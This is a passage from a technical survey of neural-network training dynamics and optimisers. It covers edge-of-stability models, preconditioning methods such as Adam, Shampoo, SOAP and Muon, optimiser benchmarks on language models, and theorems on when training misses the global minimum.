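Two competing models describe the jumps in more detail than the central flow. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive sets of weights as the ends of a rod. The middle of the rod follows the average of the gradients at its two ends, and a second equation governs the rod's length and direction. On a quadratic, the rod shrinks if the sharpness is below 2/η and grows if it is above. In its original form, Rod Flow was about as accurate as the central flow on three small networks, and more accurate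 on the convolutional one, but Regis and Chewi started it only after the turbulence at the onset of the edge of stability had passed.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) tracks the midpoint of the jumps, one direction and the jump size a. The size grows when the sharpness s is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below, following da/dt = (s − 2/η)a, where one step of gradient descent takes time η. The size therefore lags behind the sharpness, so the model reproduces the overshoot and the loss spikes at the onset, which the central flow smooths away. At the coarsest setting, simulating the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent, because each step needs two gradients and one Hessian-vector product.

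Edge Flow also suggests ways to reduce spikes. On a small fully connected network, Marion found that the loss spike almost disappeared when he split each step of the midpoint into eight smaller ones, although the sharpness still settled around 2/η. Making the jumps slightly larger from the beginning also reduced the spike, because self-stabilisation then started sooner. He suggests adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large training runs but has not tested this at scale.

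By November the central flow and Rod Flow had turned out to be closely related. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both from a function that Elon Litman introduced earlier that year:

A(θ, θ′) = F(θ) + F(θ′) − ‖θ − θ′‖²/(2η).

Its gradient is zero either when θ = θ′ is a stationary point of F or when gradient descent jumps between θ and θ′ forever, as it does between (2, 20) and (−2, 20) in the example. Rod Flow averages only over single jumps, while the central flow also averages over whole cycles of self-stabilisation. The new derivation also corrected an error in the original Rod Flow, and the corrected version can follow a run through the onset.

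Regis and Chewi compared the models on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer, each trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. On the first two, Rod Flow stayed three to four times closer to the actual weights than the next-best model. On the Vision Transformer, the errors of all five models tested, including the central flow and Edge Flow, were within a factor of two of each other. On a longer run of the fully connected network, the errors grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold, and roughly doubled again when a third did. None of these networks had more than 160,000 weights. Nobody has yet proved that any of the models tracks gradient descent on a real network.

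### Momentum, Adam and SGD

Momentum updates the weights with a running sum of past gradients, in which each older gradient counts β times as much as the one after it. In the standard version, heavy-ball momentum, the sharpness threshold on a quadratic is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. For Nesterov's version it is about 1.36/η. Cohen and colleagues found that for both versions the sharpness rose to its threshold and then levelled off.

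Adam rescales each weight's gradient, so the relevant measure is preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after the same rescaling. With β₁ = 0.9, its threshold is 38/η, ten times that for heavy-ball momentum, because Adam averages past gradients while heavy-ball momentum adds them up. In tests by Regis and Chewi with β₂ = 0.999, the preconditioned sharpness settled within a few per cent of 38/η on all three networks. Their flows for Adam followed the weights about six times more closely than a flow without jumps on the convolutional network, and 20 to 30 times more closely on the other two.

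The central flow for RMSProp also shows that the optimizer steers towards regions with lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. This effect is not obvious from the update formula.

Under SGD, the sharpness does not settle at any value that can be calculated from the step size, though larger steps and smaller batches both lead to lower sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found a looser counterpart to the full-batch pattern. At some points in training an SGD step raises the training loss on average and at others it lowers the loss, whereas a smaller step or a larger batch from the same weights would consistently lower it. In 2024 Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano proposed that the quantity that settles near 2/η under SGD is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The central flow, Rod Flow and Edge Flow still cover only full-batch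 training, and extending them to SGD is an open problem.

### Gradients that do not vanish

If the weights keep jumping across a valley, the gradient cannot go to zero. In the two-variable example, the gradient's length is 40 at every step once the run settles.

Larger networks trained with batches behave similarly. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024, *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections, using both SGD with momentum and AdamW. The gradient norm barely fell on GPT-2 and rose on ImageNet, while the loss improved in both cases.

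Jingzhao Zhang and three colleagues reported a related pattern in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (2022). They trained a 101-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a Transformer language model on Wikipedia text. In both cases the loss levelled off even though the weights had not reached a point where the gradient was zero.

The size of the gradient is a poor measure of progress, however, because most of it can come from the jumps. On the Vision Transformer, Cohen and colleagues found that the squared gradient norm was much smaller along the central flow than at the actual weights. In the two-variable example, the gradient has length 40 at each of the two points the run visits and length 2 at their midpoint. The midpoint may therefore still be moving steadily downhill even when the gradient norm does not fall. For SGD, sampling noise also keeps the weights away from the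 bottom of the valley.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether convexity could explain why training works. They checked whether following the gradient moved the weights towards θ*, the final weights of an earlier run, and computed the ratio

Σₜ ∇F(θₜ)·(θₜ − θ*) / Σₜ (F(θₜ) − F(θ*)).

For a convex loss this ratio is at least 1. If it is between 0 and 1, the standard proof that the average loss approaches F(θ*) still works, but the guarantee is weaker by a factor of one over the ratio. The ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 on BERT, which would make the guarantee at most ten times worse. On GPT-2 and ImageNet it was negative. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who found that gradient steps on that data set point towards the final weights after the first few epochs. The GPT-2 and ImageNet results suggest that this does not extend to harder problems. A negative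 ratio does not prove that the run was heading for a worse solution, since θ* is only one of many possible end points.

In a more local test, however, the loss between one step and the next looked convex on average in most runs, including those on GPT-2, but not in those on ImageNet. The edge of stability alone could produce this result. Cohen and colleagues note that a loss can look locally convex along the path just because the weights are jumping across directions that curve upwards, even though the Hessian usually has negative eigenvalues too.

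### Convergence of the distribution

Zhang and his colleagues explained why the loss can stay level while the weights keep changing. They proved that the distribution of the weights over time approaches one that a further training step leaves approximately unchanged. If a step leaves the distribution unchanged, it also leaves the average loss unchanged.

In the one-weight network from the first section, whose two examples have targets 1 and −1, SGD with η = 0.1 leaves the weight w with mean zero and variance 0.053. Following the slope lowers the loss by about 0.0053 per step on average. Choosing examples at random raises it by the same amount, so the average loss stays at 0.526. The two-variable example reaches the same kind of balance without randomness, because its distribution consists of two points, each visited half the time.

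The result gives no information about how low the loss is. In the two-variable example, the distribution converges at both step sizes, but the loss ends at 42 with η = 0.1 and at 0 with η = 0.05.

This leaves mainly the weakest sense of convergence, in which the loss approaches a limit, and even that usually holds only for an average over many steps. F∞, the loss that a run would approach if it went on forever, then has to mean this long-run average. In the example, the jumps account for 40 of the 42 units of remaining loss. Averaging the weights over two successive steps would immediately remove those 40 units, leaving a loss of 2.

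### The case for stationary-point theory

The measurements do not contradict the theorems. For SGD with a constant step size, Ghadimi and Lan's bound on the average squared gradient norm tends to Lησ² rather than zero as training continues, where σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. In the one-weight network this limit is 0.1, and the actual value is 0.053. But the theorems often do not apply, because the bound requires η to be at most 1/L, and at the edge of stability L is at least 2/η. Substituting L = 2/η anyway would give a limit of 2σ², which a gradient larger than the noise could satisfy.

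The theorems are more relevant at the end of training, when developers shrink the step size. In the two-variable example, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.05 after the run has settled sets x to zero in a single step. The loss drops from 42 to 2, then falls to zero as y moves to 22. From then on, the run behaves as classical theory describes. In a real network, the sharpness starts to rise again after the cut, so a run may reach the edge a second time unless the step size keeps shrinking.

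Stationary points can also be redefined for training at the edge of stability. The central flow stops where the gradient is zero, or where the gradient is nonzero but no direction that keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η lowers the loss to first order. The midpoint (0, 20) is a stopping point of the second type. A theory built around these points would have the same aim as the classical one, but nobody has yet proved convergence rates for it on general networks.

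An assumption can help theorists find good methods even if it is false for the networks that people train. Tran and colleagues point out that theorists design optimisers by deriving a guarantee for a whole family of methods and choosing the member with the best bound. AdaGrad came about this way, and it later inspired Adam. But none of the assumptions that Tran and colleagues tested, including the usual ones about the Hessian, reliably accounted for how well training went. They recommend that theorists measure the specific quantities their proofs rely on during real training runs, since the inequalities in a proof can hold even where the general assumptions behind them fail.

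## Ill-conditioning and faster optimisers, 2015 to 2026

At the edge of stability, the sharpest direction limits the step size to about 2 divided by its curvature, which is far too small for the flatter directions. In a direction with a thousandth of the largest curvature, each step removes only 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance. A run can therefore be stable and heading for a good solution but still be far from it when the allotted computation runs out. Since 2015, much of the work on faster optimisers has focused on evening out the curvature with little enough computation for networks with billions of weights.

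### Counting steps on a quadratic

On a quadratic, gradient descent acts on each principal direction separately. Along a direction of curvature λ, one step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 1/L, the flattest direction has λ = L/κ, so each step multiplies the distance along it by 1 − 1/κ, which is less than e^(−1/κ). After t steps the total distance is at most e^(−t/κ) of the original, and cutting it to a fraction ε takes about κ ln(1/ε) steps. The excess loss depends on the square of the distance, so cutting it to the same fraction takes about half as many steps.

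Momentum does better by reusing the previous move. The heavy-ball version is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

Along a direction of curvature λ, the distance z follows zₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)zₜ − βzₜ₋₁. It shrinks like powers of the two roots of r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0, whose product is β. If ηλ lies between (1 − √β)² and (1 + √β)², the roots are complex conjugates, so both have size √β whatever the curvature. The best settings put the smallest and largest curvatures at the two ends of this range, which requires √β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). Distances then shrink by a factor of about 1 − 2/√κ per step, and the step count grows like √κ ln(1/ε).

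The table gives the steps needed on ½(x² + κy²) until x and y are both below a hundredth of their starting values.

| Method | κ = 100 | κ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 1/L | 458 | 46,000 |
| Gradient descent, best constant η | 230 | 23,000 |
| Heavy-ball momentum, best η and β | 45 | 580 |

The momentum figures are higher than expected from √κ alone because the two curvatures are at the ends of the band. There the two roots coincide, and the distance shrinks like t(√β)ᵗ rather than (√β)ᵗ.

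Practitioners rarely know κ, and the common choice β = 0.9 is ideal only when κ is about 1,400. Noisy gradients also reduce the gain from momentum, because a steady gradient g eventually moves the weights by ηg/(1 − β) per step, and larger effective steps add more noise to the weights. Even with exact gradients, any method that uses only gradients needs a number of steps that grows at least like √κ on some quadratics with many weights, so a faster method needs information about the curvature.

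### What the Hessian of a network looks like

The Gauss-Newton matrix is a part of the Hessian that is easy to analyse. For a single example, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and C the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Hessian of F is the average of JᵀCJ over the examples, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix, plus terms in which the slope of the loss multiplies the curvature of the network's outputs. For squared error, these terms are zero at weights that fit every example exactly, so the Hessian there equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

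Each training example adds at most one non-zero eigenvalue to the Gauss-Newton matrix per network output. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the matrix has at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so a network with 1.2 million weights has at least 700,000 directions in which this matrix has no curvature. The argument doesn't guarantee any such directions for language models, because their training tokens (words or pieces of words) far outnumber their weights.

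Researchers have measured the same crowding of eigenvalues at zero. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun computed exact Hessians of small networks and found most eigenvalues in a bulk around zero and a few far above it. Later work linked the number of these outliers to the number of classes. The Hessian of a large network is too big to write down, but multiplying it by a vector takes only a little more computation than a gradient. Researchers estimate the whole distribution of eigenvalues by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by vectors, starting from random ones. Behrooz Ghorbani, Shankar Krishnan and Ying Xiao did this in 2019 for networks trained on ImageNet.

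With curvatures this close to zero, κ is enormous or undefined, and the rate above gives no useful bound. A direction with exactly zero curvature does not slow training on a quadratic, because moving along it does not change the loss. The slow part of training comes from curvatures that are small but not zero. Suppose the excess loss is split equally among directions with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and an outlier at 100 limits η to 0.01. The loss in a direction of curvature λ falls to about a third after roughly 50/λ steps, or 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 steps respectively. Each successive quarter of the excess loss takes ten times as many steps to reduce as the one before, so the loss curve has a long, slow tail even though training has not stalled.

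An experiment by Minhak Song, Kwangjun Ahn and Chulhee Yun in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2024) supports this picture. Earlier researchers had noticed that the gradient lies mostly within the few sharpest directions. The training loss stopped falling when Song, Ahn and Yun kept only the part of each update along these directions, but training went about as well as before when they removed that part. This is consistent with training at the edge of stability, where the gradient's large component along the sharp directions mostly makes the weights jump from side to side.

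### Preconditioning two variables

A preconditioner is a matrix P that rescales the gradient before the step:

θ ← θ − ηP∇F(θ).

On ½(x² + 100y²), a preconditioner P that divides the y-gradient by 100 makes both curvatures equal to 1, so one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum from any starting point. In general, preconditioned gradient descent behaves like gradient descent on a loss whose Hessian is P^(½)HP^(½), where H is the original Hessian. If P = H⁻¹, the new Hessian is the identity matrix, and the method is Newton's method.

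Rescaling each weight separately works here only because the valley runs along an axis. Turn the same valley by 45 degrees and the loss becomes

F(x, y) = 25.25x² − 49.5xy + 25.25y².

The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but now along the directions (1, −1) and (1, 1). The second derivative is 50.5 in both x and y, so dividing each gradient component by its own second derivative shrinks both by the same factor and leaves κ at 100. Only a preconditioner that mixes x and y can lower κ.

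Inverting a neural network's Hessian takes too much computation, and the inverse also reverses the step along directions of negative curvature. Most methods therefore approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for squared error or cross-entropy. This matrix can still be singular, so methods add a small constant to its diagonal or limit the length of the step. For example, at the saddle of the two-neuron loss (vw − 1)², the Hessian has curvatures 2 and −2 and the Gauss-Newton matrix is zero.

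### From Adam to Muon

Adam uses the approximation that takes the least computation. If a classifier's predicted probabilities are right, the average of the squared per-example gradients equals the diagonal of the Gauss-Newton matrix, so dividing by √v roughly divides each weight's gradient by the square root of that weight's curvature. On ½(x² + 100y²), this changes the curvatures from 1 and 100 to 1 and 10, and the best constant step size then takes 23 steps instead of 230. Dividing by √v doesn't help on the tilted valley. The link to curvature also weakens as batches grow, because v then contains more of the squared average gradient and less of the spread between examples.

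Even this crude rescaling can matter a great deal for language models. In *Evolution of Optimization Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 optimisers on image networks and a Llama language model. Training with plain SGD collapsed on the language model, which they attribute to that model's very uneven curvature.

The other methods use the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix. For one example, the layer's gradient is eaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and e is the error signal that backpropagation delivers to its output. Each entry of the layer's curvature block is an average over examples of a product of two entries of a and two of e. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces this average with the average of the product of the two a entries times the average of the product of the two e entries. It keeps A, the average of aaᵀ, and E, the average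 of eeᵀ, and updates the layer by E⁻¹GA⁻¹, where G is the layer's gradient. For a 1,000 × 1,000 layer, the curvature block has 10¹² entries, while A and E together have two million.

Shampoo (2018) needs only the gradients. It accumulates L = ΣGGᵀ for the rows and R = ΣGᵀG for the columns, and its update is L^(−¼)GR^(−¼). SOAP (2024) rotates the gradient into the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of L and R, applies Adam there, and rotates the result back. On a problem like the tilted valley, this rotation can align the coordinates with the valley, so that dividing entry by entry works again.

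Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, averages the gradients as Adam does but stores no curvature estimate. The average has the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the matrix's principal directions and Σ holds its singular values, the strengths with which it acts along those directions. Muon sets every singular value to 1 and subtracts a multiple of the result, UVᵀ, from the weights. If Shampoo kept only the current gradient, it would also set that gradient's singular values to 1, because its two inverse fourth roots cancel them exactly.

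A 2 × 2 gradient with 1.1 in the diagonal entries and 0.9 in the other two has singular values of 2 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1), so gradient descent moves ten times as far in the first direction. Adam's first step replaces every entry with 1, which removes the second direction. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which gives both directions equal weight.

Computing singular values exactly is slow on the chips that train networks, so Muon uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. Its simplest form starts from X = M/‖M‖, where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and repeats

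X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each repetition leaves U and V unchanged and replaces every singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which pushes any value between 0 and 1 towards 1. In the example the singular values start at 0.995 and 0.0995. The smaller one goes to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.84, 0.97 and 0.998, so eight repetitions are enough to bring it close to 1. Smaller starting values need more repetitions, since each one multiplies a value by at most 1.5.

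Implementations use a higher power and tuned coefficients to get there faster. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, give the whole algorithm as

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

X ← M/‖M‖, then 16 times: X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

W ← (1 − ηδ)W − η√(max(m, n)) X,

with β₁ = 0.9, weight decay δ = 0.1, and values of a, b and c that change from one repetition to the next. The factor √(max(m, n)) makes the typical entry of the update about 1, whatever the shape of the layer. When Khona and colleagues carried a learning rate over from AdamW, they also multiplied by about 0.2, because Adam's averaged steps are usually shorter than η by about that factor.

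The table compares the storage each method needs for one 1,000 × 1,000 layer, counting only what the formulas above require.

| Method | Update for a gradient G | Extra numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton on the layer | Inverse of the full block times G | 1,000,000 million |
| Adam | Each entry of the average divided by √v | 2 million |
| K-FAC | E⁻¹GA⁻¹ | 2 million |
| Shampoo | L^(−¼)GR^(−¼) | 2 million |
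| SOAP | Adam in the eigenvectors of L and R | 6 million |
| Muon | UVᵀ of the averaged gradient | 1 million |

### What a full Gauss-Newton step would save

These methods all discard curvature information, and until 2025 nobody had measured how much this hurts training on a Transformer language model. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) trained models of 45 and 150 million weights with full Gauss-Newton steps, without forming the Gauss-Newton matrix. At each step they replaced the network by its linear approximation at the current weights and the loss by its quadratic approximation. A full Gauss-Newton step goes to the minimum of the resulting problem. They approached this minimum with many small steps of Muon, then searched along the line from the old weights to the new ones for the best step length.

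The experiment measured how many steps the 150-million-weight model needed to reach a validation loss of 3.25, using batches large enough that increasing their size would not have helped. All runs began from the same short AdamW warm-up.

| Method | Steps to a loss of 3.25 | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million |
| Layerwise Gauss-Newton | 78 | 120 million |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million |
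| Muon | About 860 | 40 million |

Full Gauss-Newton needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP and 16 times fewer than Muon. The paper's abstract gives 5.4 for both, but its step counts support that figure only for SOAP. The layerwise version ignores curvature between layers and still needed 3.7 times fewer steps than SOAP. Most of the remaining gain therefore seems to lie in estimating each layer's own curvature better, as K-FAC, Shampoo and SOAP try to do. Abreu and colleagues also tried keeping the exact cross-entropy on the linearised network. This hardly changed the result, so the quadratic approximation of the loss does little harm.

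Gauss-Newton's advantage depended on very large batches. When the 150-million-weight model trained on a fixed 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton did about equally well with batches of up to 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW stayed above 4.4. AdamW reached a loss of 3.4 on the same data with batches of 1.2 million tokens, by taking far more steps.

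The step count also excludes the work inside each step. Each inner Muon step used about 131,000 tokens, so one Gauss-Newton step on 240 million tokens contained roughly 1,800 sequential Muon steps, and all 54 contained nearly 100,000. Ordinary Muon with the same small batches would take as many sequential steps on the real network, and Abreu and colleagues treat its loss as the best their method could achieve. They report that their implementation runs about 1.5 times slower than standard training and present it as a target for methods that need less computation, not as a replacement for them.

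### Optimisers compared on the same data

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models, with up to 720 million weights, to compare 11 optimisers. They tuned each optimiser separately and ranked them by final validation loss. On the largest models, with batches of a million tokens, two variants of Adam ranked highest: AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients, and MARS, which uses variance reduction to cancel part of the gradient noise. A version of Muon with weight decay on all weights did well at every size they tried.

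SOAP beat AdamW on the 720-million-weight model in runs of up to about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for how long to train. In longer runs, AdamW overtook it. Short comparisons can therefore favour a method that reduces the loss quickly at first without reaching a lower final loss.

Details unrelated to curvature affected the results as much as the choice of method. Muon without weight decay on its matrices did much worse than Muon with it. Lowering the learning rate to 1 per cent of its peak gave clearly lower losses than stopping at 10 per cent. Semenov and colleagues found that, for a model with 583 million weights, setting the final learning rate, the weight decay and an extra penalty term as in popular training code could reverse the ranking of AdamW and SOAP. An earlier comparison that favoured SOAP had used such settings.

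Khona and colleagues trained at a much larger scale, using a dense model with 8 billion weights and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. They trained on 1 or 3 trillion tokens, in batches of 25 million to 100 million. On the 30-billion model at 25 million tokens per batch, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and had fewer spikes. As the batch grew, AdamW became unstable and less token-efficient, while Muon and SOAP kept most of their efficiency. A version of SOAP with a more stable estimate of the gradient statistics stayed slightly ahead of Muon for most of the run.

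SOAP first had to be modified, because its standard code recomputes the eigenvectors only about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. This caused oscillations that died away on a 621-million-weight model, but training diverged on the 8-billion-weight model. Recomputing the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient removed the instability but required more computation.

Batch size is a plausible reason the two studies disagree about SOAP, since the smallest batch in NVIDIA's optimiser comparisons was at least ten times the largest in the 2025 benchmark. Tuning also differed. Khona and colleagues chose learning rates that made the average update size equal across optimisers, which saves much computation but does not find each method's best setting. They also did not tune the optimisers' small constant ε.

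Each comparison trains the same network on the same data with different optimisers. If one optimiser ends at a lower training loss than another, the difference is a lower limit on the other's optimisation error, which a single run could not provide. The same reasoning applied to the 56-layer network that did worse than a 20-layer one. The 2025 benchmark measured loss on held-out text, so its limit is only approximate. Neither study shows how far the better optimiser's final loss is from F*.

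### Steps and hours

Training time is the number of steps times the time per step, and a better preconditioner usually makes each step slower. Muon's relative overhead falls as the batch grows. For a square layer of width 4,096, sixteen Newton-Schulz iterations take 48 matrix products, or 48 × 4,096³ multiplications. Backpropagation needs about 3 × 4,096² multiplications per token, so with 25 million tokens per batch Muon adds about 0.3 per cent. SOAP also has to update eigenvectors, which is slower and harder to spread over many chips.

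Semenov and colleagues timed 100 steps of each optimiser on one chip, for models with 30 million to a billion weights. The times were similar for every optimiser except SOAP, which became relatively slower as models grew. This test left out communication between chips. Adam can update any fragment of a matrix separately, whereas Muon and SOAP need the whole matrix in one place, and Khona and colleagues rebuilt part of their training software to avoid waiting for the matrix to be assembled. Abreu and colleagues note that Shampoo beat Adam by 28 per cent in AlgoPerf, a competition that times how long training takes to reach a set target.

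The larger saving in time comes from parallel hardware. A run on 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens and 40,000 steps with batches of 75 million. With three times as many chips, the second run could finish in about a third of the time if the optimiser makes good use of the bigger batch. Doubling the batch almost halves the number of steps as long as noise limits the step size. Past a critical batch size, curvature limits it instead, and further tokens are wasted. For the 150-million-weight model in the Gauss-Newton experiments, the critical batch size was around 4 million tokens for AdamW and 12 million for SOAP and Muon, while Gauss-Newton still benefited from larger batches at 40 million.

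### One pass through the data

Language-model developers usually have more text than their computing budget lets them train on, so they use most of it about once. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, 2007) explains how this affects the choice of optimiser. It splits the excess error on new data into the same three parts as Jiao and colleagues, but calls the statistical part, which comes from having only a finite sample, the estimation error. If data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, one should reduce the optimisation error to nearly zero. If computing time is the limit, repeating old examples leaves less time for new ones, so some optimisation error is worth accepting.

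In the one-weight network that predicts w for every input, SGD with step size 1/t at step t computes the running average of the targets. After n examples, this average exactly minimises the training loss on them. Its excess error on new data is σ²/(2n), where σ² is the variance of the targets. A second pass over the same examples does not reduce this error, while the same computation on n new examples halves it.

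When curvature is uneven, a single pass is no longer enough. Suppose one weight has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1. A step size of 1/(100t) averages perfectly for the first weight, but the second weight's starting error shrinks only as t^(−0.01), so 87 per cent of it remains after a million examples. A step size of 1/t suits the second weight but leaves the first with about 50 times the minimum variance, even when the early steps are capped to prevent divergence. With a preconditioner that equalises the two curvatures, 1/t is right for both.

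Bottou and Bousquet's general result has the same form. The time SGD needs to reach an excess error ε grows like κ²/ε and does not depend on the number of training examples. Using curvature information removes the κ² factor but does not improve the dependence on ε. Gradient descent on the full data set needs far fewer steps, but each step requires a pass over all the examples, so SGD can reach a given excess error sooner even though it is a poor optimiser of the training loss.

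Speed error dominates in large language-model training because the budget fixes the number of tokens in advance, and the run stops when they are used up, whether or not the loss has levelled off. Nobody observes F∞, so the global error of such a run is unknown.

### Falling loss from one model to the next

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of loss that is easy to mistake for a record of optimisation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that AI companies could share. The plotted quantity, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This is the usual training loss, measured here on text that the models had not trained on.

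*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on one fixed set of code from OpenAI's own software. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year, then by about 17 per cent a year.

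The fall is real progress in prediction, but it does not show that optimisation error fell seven times faster. The loss on held-out text is the sum of the text's unpredictability, which no model can remove, and the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. A larger network lowers the approximation error, more text lowers the estimation error, and a training mix with more code matches this particular test better. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, the loss was near zero, so the optimisation error had to be near zero too. Here nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so no value of the loss limits the optimisation error in this way.

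Scale and method seem to have changed together. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the bend, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large increase in computing power within a few months. gw bases this account on public remarks and estimates, and presents it as the default hypothesis against which to test others.

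Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the series may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If the same file takes 90 tokens instead of 100, an equally good model has a loss per token about 11 per cent higher. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), also falls, but the two companies' values are hard to compare because their test data and tokens differ.

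Raschka would like to see OpenAI's series plotted against training computation instead of time. That plot would help distinguish the effect of using more computation from the effect of using it better. Crediting the optimiser would still require holding the network and the data fixed, as the benchmarks do.

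## How often training misses the global minimum, 2024 to 2026

Comparing optimisers on one network shows that the worse run could have reached a lower loss, but not how far the better run is from the global minimum F*. Since 2024 theorists have proved that if a network cannot fit its data exactly, SGD and Adam will almost certainly miss the global minimum once the network is large enough. The theorems do not give the size of the gap, which has to be measured on problems whose optimum is known, and these are mostly small.

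### Neurons that never switch on

In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Their loss is the squared error over the whole input distribution rather than a finite training set. They proved that the probability that the loss stays above its minimum tends to one as the width grows. The proof covers SGD, momentum, AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam.

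A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b outputs zero whenever w·x + b is negative. If this holds for every possible input at initialization, small changes to w, b or the neuron's output weight don't affect the network's output. The partial derivatives for these parameters are therefore zero, so neither SGD nor Adam ever changes them, and the neuron stays inactive.

If the input is a single number between −1 and 1, a neuron with weight w and bias b is inactive on every input when b is below −|w|. This has probability ¼ at the start of training if w and b are drawn independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution. The chance of having fewer than three inactive neurons is then 9 per cent in a network with 20 neurons and about two in ten billion in one with 100.

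A network with inactive neurons computes only what a narrower network could. Three spare neurons are enough to do better, because they can form a narrow triangular bump around a point c:

ReLU(x − c + δ) − 2ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − δ).

The bump is zero except within δ of c, so adding a multiple of a narrow enough bump corrects the network's error at c without changing its output on any other example. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, proved a general version for deep ReLU networks and finite training sets. If F* is positive, the inputs are distinct, and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer are inactive, the loss cannot get arbitrarily close to F*. The probability of missing F* approaches one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer widens or the network deepens.

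The step sizes in this theorem can be any real numbers, including zero and negative ones, so the proof depends on the starting weights and hardly at all on the training. Tuning the optimiser would not help, but a different start might. With zero starting biases and inputs on both sides of zero, no first-layer neuron starts inactive. Jentzen and Riekert's theorem does not cover zero starting biases, a common choice, because it assumes random ones.

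Networks can also need to be very wide to come near the limit. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, and all starting weights and biases drawn from the same normal distribution, a neuron has about a six in a million chance of being inactive, so a layer would need roughly half a million neurons to have three inactive ones on average. The width needed in practice is probably smaller, because real data fill only part of that input range and a neuron that is off on every training example is stuck too. But an image network with thousands of inputs could be very far from the theorem's limit.

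Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, proved that training has a positive probability of missing the optimal loss over the whole data distribution. The result holds for any fully connected network whose activation function is flat on some interval, as the ReLU is. They concede that this is a weak conclusion, since the probability could be tiny. They could show that it approaches one, but only for very deep networks.

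In very deep networks, a whole layer can be inactive. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs are never negative, so it is off whenever its weights and bias are all negative. With two neurons per layer, this has probability 1/8 for each neuron and 1/64 for both. Over 100 such layers, the chance that at least one layer is inactive is at least 79 per cent. If that happens, the network's output is the same for every input and stays so during training. With ten neurons per layer, the chance that a given layer is inactive for this reason is about 10⁻³³.

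A dead start is a serious failure, unlike the loss of a few neurons, but restarting is an effective remedy. If 79 per cent of starts are dead, ten independent starts are all dead about 10 per cent of the time. Dereich and colleagues describe a related result, in which the expected error stays above a positive level if the network is deep enough relative to its width and is restarted few enough times relative to its size.

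### A miss can be very small

These theorems look as if they contradict the proofs that wide networks reach a global minimum, but the assumptions hardly overlap.

| | Wide-network proofs | Non-convergence theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible loss | Zero | Above zero |
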